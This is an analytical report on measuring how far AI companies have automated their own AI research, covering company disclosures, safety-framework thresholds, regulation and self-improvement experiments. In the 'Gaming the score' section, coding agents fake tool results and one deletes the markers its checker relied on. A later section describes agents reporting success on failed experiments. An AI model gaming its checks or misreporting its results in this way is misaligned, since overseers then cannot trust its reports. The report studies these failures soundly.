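Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics. These are the main ones, grouped by what they would reveal:

| Question | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Could AI do the research? | Tests on AI research tasks; randomised comparisons of people and AI |
| How much does it do already? | Staff surveys; how researchers spend their time; use of AI in high-stakes decisions |
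| What is the company paying for? | Number of researchers; how it divides its compute; share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour |
| Are people still in control? | Reviews of whether oversight caught past errors; incidents of AI subverting its instructions or controls; lists of what AI systems have permission to do |

No single metric tracks automation reliably, so the paper recommends reading the metrics together. For example, it would be worrying if AI systems made more high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in the systems' work. The spending metrics would be especially useful for judging whether the threshold is near, because they would help fill the gaps in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, and the paper rates them as relatively easy to collect. It suggests that governments could gather sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps combine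 them across the industry. A combined figure would fit Burtsev's point about companies that learn from each other, but it could hide one company pulling ahead.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined levels of AI research ability that are supposed to trigger extra precautions. According to Cotra, the threshold Anthropic adopted in July 2026 has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from more compute or other inputs.

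The table compares this with OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| Threshold | What triggers it | When it would trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | After acceleration begins, unless the company acts on a forecast |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI that helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Probably before |
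| OpenAI, "Critical", first route | An AI research scientist better than any human one | Around full automation |
| OpenAI, "Critical", second route | A generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Long after |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use has substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | After |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Around full automation |

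The 17-month calculation shows how much the choice matters. In that model, progress is twice as fast after about nine and a half months, five times as fast after 15 and ten times as fast after 17. A company that waited for progress to double in speed would have seven to eight months left before the tenfold speed-up, while one that waited for several months of fivefold progress would already have passed it. OpenAI's first route is meant to catch the problem sooner, but full automation may itself come after acceleration has started.

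In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

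The measurements are too imprecise for a threshold of two, so more careful reading would not have settled the matter. The 95% interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025, which makes the second condition hard to judge as well. The threshold is a poor warning because a company may have crossed it months before anyone can agree that it has, though the words "or expect" would let Anthropic act sooner if it chose to.

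### Which signs come first

This ranking is a judgment based on how the loop works, since nobody has yet watched one cross the threshold.

| Timing | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Early | AI completes long research tasks at 80% reliability, including the kinds on which it used to fail every time |
| Early | Agents keep making progress on open research problems as spending on them rises |
| Early | Running AI systems takes a fast-growing share of research budgets |
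| Simultaneous | Each new model raises research productivity by more than the threshold, about 15% per ECI point on current estimates |
| Simultaneous | Algorithms improve at an increasing rate while staff and compute stay constant |
| Late | Capabilities as a whole improve at two or five times the old pace |
| Late | Companies need far fewer researchers |
| Late | AI shows up clearly in productivity and GDP |

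The early signs could all appear without research then accelerating, because AI might do a lot of research and still run short of compute or good ideas. The later signs are easier for outsiders to see but could come too late to be useful. In one survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. That is weak evidence about the self-improvement loop, which could be well past the threshold before most firms noticed.

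The simultaneous signs are the most informative, and only AI companies can measure them. When a company finishes a new model, it could give randomly chosen research teams access a few weeks before the others and compare what the two groups achieve. Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial of how extra capability affects productivity. The trial would need many teams and a good measure of research output, because it might have to distinguish a 9% gain, at which the self-improvement loop fades, from a 15% gain, at which it sustains itself.

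## What do AI companies report, and what stays out of sight?

AI companies have begun to publish some of the evidence that only they can collect. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported how much of their own programming and research AI does. AI has clearly taken over a lot of this work. But most of the figures measure activity, while the test for self-sustaining acceleration is how much extra progress that activity produces.

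### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase. Before the company released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, because Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude. Its tracing has gaps, and some of the other lines came from ordinary code-generating programs rather than people.

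The share of code Claude writes is a poor measure of how much faster engineers work, though. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 important lines a day, while Claude adds 900 lines of scripts that nobody would have bothered to write before. Claude's share is 90%, but the engineer's main work is no faster. Redwood Research made a similar argument in October 2025 and guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

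Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. In July, METR (2026) worked out what an eightfold rise in code would mean for a researcher's output as a whole. In its model, researchers divide their time between coding and other work, and change the division when AI makes coding faster. The result depends on s, the share of their time that coding took before AI, and σ, here the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. If σ is 1, researchers keep dividing their time as before, so eight times as much code means that coding is eight times faster. Their total output then rises by a factor of

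U = 8^s

This is about 2.8 if coding used to take half their time, and 1.9 if it took 30%.

METR points out that σ makes little difference to U. Suppose again that coding took half the time. If σ is 0.5, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it, so to merge eight times as much code they must code about 23 times faster. U is still only 2.7, because the other work holds them back. If σ is 2, they spend more of their time coding, a speed-up of 4.8 is enough, and U is 2.9. The model assumes the average line of code is worth as much as it was in 2024. If AI has added a lot of less useful lines, the gain is smaller.

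Staff gave higher estimates. The fourfold gain used earlier to test for acceleration was the median answer in a March poll of 130 research staff, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's previous risk report and found that a company staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

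People can also overestimate the gain by counting work they would otherwise have skipped. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have paid someone to spend four years on them. In METR's May survey (2026), the technical workers who said AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 also said it made them about three times as fast.

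Controlled trials can err in the other direction. In February, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers in its trial were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

Anthropic has already found that human review is a bottleneck. Its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, so extra code does not turn into extra progress.

### Who decides what to try next

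AI writing more code would not lead to full automation if people still had to make all the important decisions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. For the first measure, Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, describes this 26% as work that Claude leads. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly near complete by the end of that year.

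Such a steep rise in five months matters a great deal if the measure is sound, but the percentage depends on how people count the work. If a project consisted of 99 routine jobs and one decision about whether to carry on, an AI system might do 99% of the project by one count while a person still made the decision, which mattered most. The total amount of work can also grow. If people did as much in August as in March, AI only had to add about a third to the total to reach 26%, and whether that sped up research depends on how useful the extra work was.

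Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgment directly. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction while investigating an open-ended problem with Claude, such as why a training run kept crashing. The sessions took place from January to March 2026. Anthropic gave various Claude models each session up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred the proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

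Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had made a poor choice. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If research consisted of equal numbers of both kinds of moment, a model that scored 64% on one and 20% on the other would win about 42% of the time. A company also couldn't have Claude take over only at the bad moments, because researchers don't know in advance which those are. The improvement between models is better evidence than the 64% itself, because all the models faced the same 129 moments, but with a sample that small, chance could account for several of the 13 points.

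Claude does much better when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result does not mean that real training runs could be 52 times faster.

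In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents had far more working time than the two researchers, although that extra time is part of the reason for using agents.

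### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. OpenAI uses this term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) called the disclosure unusually detailed, and it does contain more about everyday work than most company announcements. OpenAI acknowledges that the numbers it reports are hard to translate into research progress.

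| What OpenAI found | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|
| In mid-August, AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour | That is about one agent running day and night for each person, and an agent can spend all night on a dead end |
| The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth over $7,000 | OpenAI's own costs may be lower, and the figures show what goes into research rather than what comes out |
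| Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since at least January 2025 | Researchers also had much more compute |
| Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help | The problems that agents solve may not be the ones limiting research |
| Agents succeeded at more of the tasks researchers gave them | People had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours |

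OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that people still have the advantage in choosing what to work on.

The spending figures are relevant to the acceleration test because running AI systems may no longer be a small part of the research budget. At $600 a day, the median researcher uses about $150,000 of AI in a year of 250 working days. Calculating AI's share of the budget would require the average researcher's use, OpenAI's actual costs and its spending on experiments, none of which are in OpenAI's figures. The 100-fold growth in AI coding's share of OpenAI's research compute is also hard to interpret without the starting share. It could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly matter, or from 0.5% to 50%.

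In the statement Chan and colleagues quote, Google gives no numbers and says only that staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. That description would fit both a company whose researchers occasionally asked a chatbot for suggestions and one where agents did nearly everything. Because each company chose its own measures, outsiders can't tell which has automated the most.

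### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to understate

A company that appears close to automating its own research looks valuable to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published some of these figures. Alarming claims can be good for business too, because they suggest that a company is responsible and has a powerful product. They may also help win support for rules that slow down competitors. Anthropic released its September measurements while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down.

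But companies also have reasons to make acceleration look smaller. Anthropic's safety framework treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a threshold. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. That seems right to me, because a reader could reasonably have taken "not yet" to mean that the threshold was some way off.

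Anthropic's earlier claims about Mythos Preview are also hard to reconcile. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines the company's estimate that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. If staff were four times as productive, doubling progress would take a 40-fold uplift. Redwood's author guessed that about fivefold would be enough if researchers did everything five times faster. On that view, either staff had overestimated their productivity or Anthropic was much closer to doubling its progress than it claimed. October's figures, a doubling of progress and a twelvefold speed-up for staff, fit Redwood's argument better than the 40-fold estimate, although the twelvefold figure came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji.

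Outside tests are some check on the companies' enthusiasm. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, its researchers tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on the organisation's real work in November, and none met the standard they expect of an employee. However, Epoch's work differs from training frontier models, and AI companies' staff can use newer systems than the ones on sale.

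The paper by Chan and colleagues is not an independent check on the company figures it cites, because its authors include Jack Clark, who co-wrote *When AI builds itself* for Anthropic, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

### The newest models go to work first

A company's staff can use a new model for research before customers know it exists, and this delay already affects what outsiders conclude. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration much more plausible and raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 times the old rate to 1.9.

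Any delay also hides more as progress speeds up. If AI is improving at twice its former pace, a three-month gap between when staff start using a model and its release hides as much progress as a six-month gap once did. If the time between models also shrinks, a company could have started building a model's successor before the public sees the original.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that an outside group can learn a lot about an AI company, though the public may see little of it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed staff about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, hiring and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for data analysis. Brinsa adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models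 but did not ask to try the models themselves.

Anthropic then had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions had mattered. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis would have helped outsiders judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue, the point on which forecasters disagree most.

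Even Anthropic's staff, who had full access, disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. More disclosure would let other researchers examine the evidence, but it might not settle the disagreement.

Other companies have also given outsiders access. In the spring, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The companies provided all of this access voluntarily.

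### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. But the law does not require them to report how much research AI does or how fast the models are improving, so officials might not learn from a summary that judges the risk to be low whether a company's research is speeding up. Companies must produce more detailed reports on individual models only when they release a model to others.

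New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, covers similar issues and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A sudden acceleration in research would not count as an incident unless something else went wrong.

In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those with the most capable models must send regulators a report on each model before putting it on the market, including how they have used it to develop or evaluate other models. These reports are useful, but they may arrive after the model has done months of research, and a model that never reaches the market may not need one. The AI Act also exempts research and development on models that have not yet reached the market.

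Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation*, found that American and European rules are often unclear about whether they cover systems that companies use only internally. Rules that do cover them tend to require an assessment at one point in time, although a company may keep changing the system afterwards. Regulators also depend on the company to tell them what it is using. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that existing rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or do not specify what companies should measure.

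### Compulsory figures and resident auditors

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to send standard reports to officials and outside auditors. The reports would cover where research gets held up and the figures missing from the acceleration test (the division of research spending, AI's share of research contributions and the growth of algorithmic efficiency). Companies would also have to explain how they oversee AI researchers and disclose incidents involving internal systems.

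The paper suggests going further at some companies. Outside evaluators could test a model before staff start using it, or auditors could work inside the company permanently, as resident examiners and inspectors already do at banks and nuclear power plants in the United States. The rules would apply to companies whose systems are among the best at AI research or exceed some fixed level of ability. A fixed level would cover more and more companies as the technology spread, while a rule for the leaders could miss a company that was behind but still capable of starting an intelligence explosion.

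OpenAI thinks the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. But a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave, and it might be most tempted to do so when they have found something important.

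The main objection to disclosure is that it might speed up the race. Anthropic explained its redactions to METR as protecting information that could accelerate other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern about research methods, and it should worry anyone who wants a slower transition. The objection is much less convincing for totals such as the share of the budget spent on running AI systems, which would teach a competitor very little. A company could also give officials, in confidence, details it would not want to publish.

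Cost seems to be a smaller problem. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work, while leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. But it covered only one company and relied partly on data that Anthropic already collected. Permanent auditors at every leading company would cost much more, and they would need to understand frontier research so well that the companies might want to hire them.

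Governments could also abuse their powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system might let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. Their warning is about powers to restrict research, but reports would make those powers more effective by showing officials which company was ahead. Sharing the data among several independent bodies would make abuse harder but create more opportunities for leaks.

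Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might produce the redacted evidence quickly, but because Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access, other companies might conclude that it is safer to give outsiders no access. A reporting requirement for every leading company would avoid that problem.

Regulators would also need figures for a whole company rather than for its best model. On August 7, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips training or testing Astra-class models fell by 59% in the work that OpenAI analysed. The number working on other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Someone monitoring only Astra would have seen a sharp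 slowdown in research, even though most of it had moved to other models.

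## What have experiments with self-improving programs found?

Researchers outside the frontier companies have built small self-improvement loops and published the code, the scores and some of the failures. These loops are far weaker than anything inside those companies, and several ran on models that are well out of date. But readers can see exactly what each program could change and whether the changes helped.

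### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues tested each change on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof.

A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the software around the model, including its prompts and tools. This agent could rewrite its scaffold but not its model. It began with one tool for running commands and another that could only view or overwrite whole files. Each round then went as follows:

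1. The system picked a parent from an archive of every working agent so far. It favoured agents with high scores and few working offspring, but even poor agents had a chance.
2. The parent examined the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposed a new feature.
3. The parent added the feature to its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted ten benchmark tasks. If it could no longer edit code, the system threw it away. Otherwise it usually went on to more tasks, up to 200 for the best agents.
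5. The new agent joined the archive with its score.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features were sensible engineering. For example, later agents could replace one piece of text without overwriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best, so part of the gain came from using more compute on each task.

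To find out how much self-modification contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran the system with parts of it removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

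When the starting agent made every change, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, though it levelled off early. Most of the full system's 30-point gain therefore needed no recursion. Letting improved agents do the editing added the other 11 points. Another sign that they were better at it is that 51% of the agents produced by the full system could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent did the editing.

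The Polyglot comparison is weaker evidence, since a ten-point gap on 50 tasks is only five tasks. The best agent's score also fell from 38% on those tasks to 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same on both. An agent picked for having the highest of many noisy scores tends to have been lucky, so its score tends to drop when it is tested on more tasks.

The archive mattered more than the self-editing. Without the archive, one bad change damaged the agent that had to make the next change, and progress almost stopped. The winning agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have missed it. People designed the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the agents couldn't edit either. A company would struggle to copy this method with frontier models, because every extra branch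 might need another very expensive training run.

### Better tools or a better model

Zhang and colleagues then ran the starting agent and the best agent with different models. The first model listed for each benchmark in this table is the one the agents had used on that benchmark during the 80 rounds.

| Benchmark and model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
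| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The researchers conclude that the improvements carry over to other models. This is convincing on SWE-bench, because the new scaffold helped the newer Claude model even more than it helped the older one. On Polyglot, though, the scaffold added barely one point once Claude replaced o3-mini, so most of the original gain may have come from working around o3-mini's weaknesses. Giving the starting agent Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised its Polyglot score to 35.6%, a higher score than 80 rounds of self-modification had achieved with o3-mini.

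A fixed model limits what a better scaffold can add. An agent that makes ten attempts and picks the best will do better than one that makes a single attempt, but only if at least one of the ten is right. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit and leave for future work an agent that rewrites its own training script and produces a new model.

Later systems change other parts of the loop. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This makes sense because an agent that is good at solving tasks may be poor at improving agents. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.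 But all four systems work on the code around a model, so the same limit applies.

### Gaming the score

Instead of running a tool, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as ordinary text, then reported that all the tests had passed. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran their system for 150 rounds to see whether it could fix this.

The agent's software added markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it had faked a tool call. One agent got a perfect score after only two changes in its lineage, by removing the code that wrote the markers. The model could still invent results, but the checker could no longer detect them. The agents had been told not to change the markers and couldn't see the checking code. This kind of cheating was more common when they could see it. The best agent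 that didn't cheat scored 1.67 out of 2.

In a longer loop the damage could spread, because a high-scoring cheat is more likely to become a parent and pass the trick to its descendants. A partial defence is to prevent agents from tampering with the measurement. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) does this by having a separate evaluator score every training run, although agents may still find a flaw in the test.

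### Improving how models are trained

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve comes closer to improving the model itself. People give it a program and an automatic way to score the results. Gemini language models propose changes to the program, evaluators run and score each version, and the best versions go into a database that supplies material for later proposals (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The Gemini models and the scoring stay fixed throughout a run.

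On more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. It also found a better way to assign jobs to computers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Those figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of training time, so speeding it up further could never have saved more than that. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving is worth about three days of ordinary progress. The system's developers called such gains moderate and said that each round of this self-improvement loop took months. But optimizing the routine took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of engineers' work, and that saving applies to every routine they try it on.

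Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company was regularly using the AlphaEvolve system to design its next AI chips. The system had also found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a job that used to take people months. The update lists many separate gains but gives no combined figure for how much faster Gemini now trains, which is the number that matters most for a feedback loop.

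It is unclear how much the evolutionary search contributes. AlphaEvolve did worse on two test problems when its developers had it start from the same program every time. However, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) argues that much simpler methods can compete with systems like AlphaEvolve. If so, most of these systems' performance comes from the language models and the automatic scoring.

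In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler system called autoresearch. An AI agent edits the file that defines a small language model and its training, trains the model for five minutes and checks whether the score has improved. A person writes the agent's instructions, and the agent can't edit the data or the scoring. Fortune reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they made a larger model train 11% faster. This is some evidence that improvements found in small experiments can carry over to larger models, although the larger model was still tiny by frontier standards.

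In a second round, the time needed to train a model to match GPT-2 fell by about 8%, from 1.8 hours to 1.65. Karpathy had told the agent to look for ideas in an existing project where people compete to speed up the same kind of training. The changes that helped included new pieces of architecture and adjusted settings. But the agent was improving a model far too weak to replace the one it ran on, so its discoveries could not improve the next round of research.

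Systems that update their own weights are rarer. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve, whose model stays fixed, with TTT-Discover, which adapts its model's weights to the problem it is working on. Adjusting the weights for one mathematical problem doesn't necessarily make the model better at AI research.

### How quickly the gains run out

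Karpathy's task has become a common testbed, so there is now some evidence about diminishing returns. *AutoScientists* (2026) had nine agents work on it in self-organising teams. They ran 75 experiments in about six hours. Most ideas failed here too, but the agents kept seven changes, which cut the model's prediction error by 2%.

*Rehearse* (2026) is more informative because it repeated a run of 100 experiments five times for each method, and a single lucky or unlucky run can mislead. With the plain method, where the agent thinks of one idea and tries it, the error fell by 3.3% in the first 30 experiments and by 7.1% over all 100. The average gain per experiment was therefore about half as large over the last 70 as over the first 30.

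But choosing experiments better made a big difference. In the full Rehearse method, the agent proposes several ideas, predicts which will work best and stores information from earlier experiments. After 30 experiments it had cut the error by 8.9%, more than the plain method managed in 100. Proposing several ideas and running the first one gave no benefit, so the improvement came from choosing well. This supports the view that good judgment can partly make up for scarce compute. On two other tasks the advantage took longer to appear, and all of these experiments were small.

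In METR's NanoGPT experiment, the agents' gains levelled off, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. On those figures, a company should use agents until their next 1% gain would cost more than $2,500, then switch to people.

Progress levelling off on one task is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. A small model with a fixed training budget can only get so good, whoever is working on it. Human researchers also run out of ideas on a narrow problem, and then they move on to another. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort just to keep growing steadily. An experiment in which the same model does the research throughout can't show whether better AI researchers would outweigh these diminishing returns.

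### Research without an automatic score

All of these systems had a number to improve. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to automate four whole machine-learning projects, from the idea to the finished paper, and three failed. Six AI agents handled stages such as generating hypotheses, planning experiments and judging results, while a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper.

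Some of the mistakes would have been obvious to a person. When one training run was slow, the coding agent treated the delay as an error and switched to a simpler standard method, abandoning the idea it was supposed to test. In another case, the agents kept testing a hypothesis even though their baseline performed 95% below established results. They also tended to report success when an experiment had clearly failed. Trehan and Chopra suspect that training models to please people encourages this, and they note that models have few records of failed research to learn from.

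The fourth project produced a paper showing that one way to detect attempts to get round a model's safety training was unreliable. Agents4Science, a conference that required AI systems as lead authors, accepted it as one of 48 papers from 254 submissions. But people chose the four ideas, after consulting the researchers whose papers had inspired them, and stopped most of the failing experiments. Even in the successful project, some meaningless output went unnoticed until a person checked. Four projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the models date from 2025.

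Sakana AI's AI Scientist, described in *Nature* in March 2026, also covers the process from idea to paper. Reviewers scored one of three papers it wrote high enough for acceptance at a conference workshop, which has an easier standard than the main conference. Trehan and Chopra point out that researchers had picked the three ideas from 40 that the system generated. The test also couldn't show self-improvement, because a paper can be acceptable to reviewers without making the next AI system any better.

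Newer systems still have some of these problems. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) collected 800 attempts by eight systems at 100 research tasks in seven fields. An AI judge sorted the failures into 45 patterns, and human experts checked a sample of 50 attempts. All eight systems shared the main kinds of failure, but some made up results much more often than others. That difference suggests that developers can reduce fabrication without a breakthrough, though the shared failures may be harder to fix.

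### What an open-ended loop would look like

None of these experiments automates the whole loop of self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code but not the language model it runs on. AlphaEvolve has improved the training of later Gemini models, but people choose the problems and build those models. The experiments show that each step can work on its own, at least where a computer can score the result. They are poor evidence of whether the steps would have a strong or weak effect when combined.

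In a better experiment, an AI system would train its successor, which would then take over the research and train the next one, for several generations with the same compute each time. For comparison, the original system would do all the research in a separate run, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. If the successors pulled further ahead of the original in each generation, improvements in AI researchers would be leading to further improvements. If both did equally well, ordinary trial and error would explain the progress.

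The test would have to include tasks that the systems had never seen and could not tamper with, and some tasks that were not scored automatically. Otherwise, a growing lead might only mean that the successors were getting better at one benchmark or at cheating on it. The gains per generation would count as new evidence of an open-ended loop only if they held steady or grew after the easy improvements had run out. Even then, a few generations could not show that the gains would continue indefinitely.

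Small models would make such a test affordable, but they may be too weak to do useful research. Frontier companies have capable enough models and could start with a cheaper version, in which an old model and a new one get the same training code and budget and the company compares what they discover. Anthropic's code-speed test already does something similar, and newer Claude models do far better on it. But people ran the projects that produced each new Claude, so the test measures how much better the models have become at one kind of AI research, but not how much of that improvement the models themselves caused.

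## Can a system trust a successor smarter than itself?

An AI system that builds its own successor has to decide whether to switch it on. The Darwin Gödel Machine decides by testing, but the theoretical Gödel machine that inspired its name requires a proof, which can cover situations nobody has tried. However, the system can't predict everything a smarter successor will do.

### Predicting the result without the moves

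If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, you could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves. They did know that it would try to win and was very good at it. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this situation *Vingean uncertainty*, after Vernor Vinge. As a system gets smarter than us, we become more sure what the result will be even though we are less able to predict what it will do.

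Suppose you write down a probability for each chess move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks moves at random using your probabilities. You assign the same probabilities to both programs' next moves, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, you have probably missed something, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

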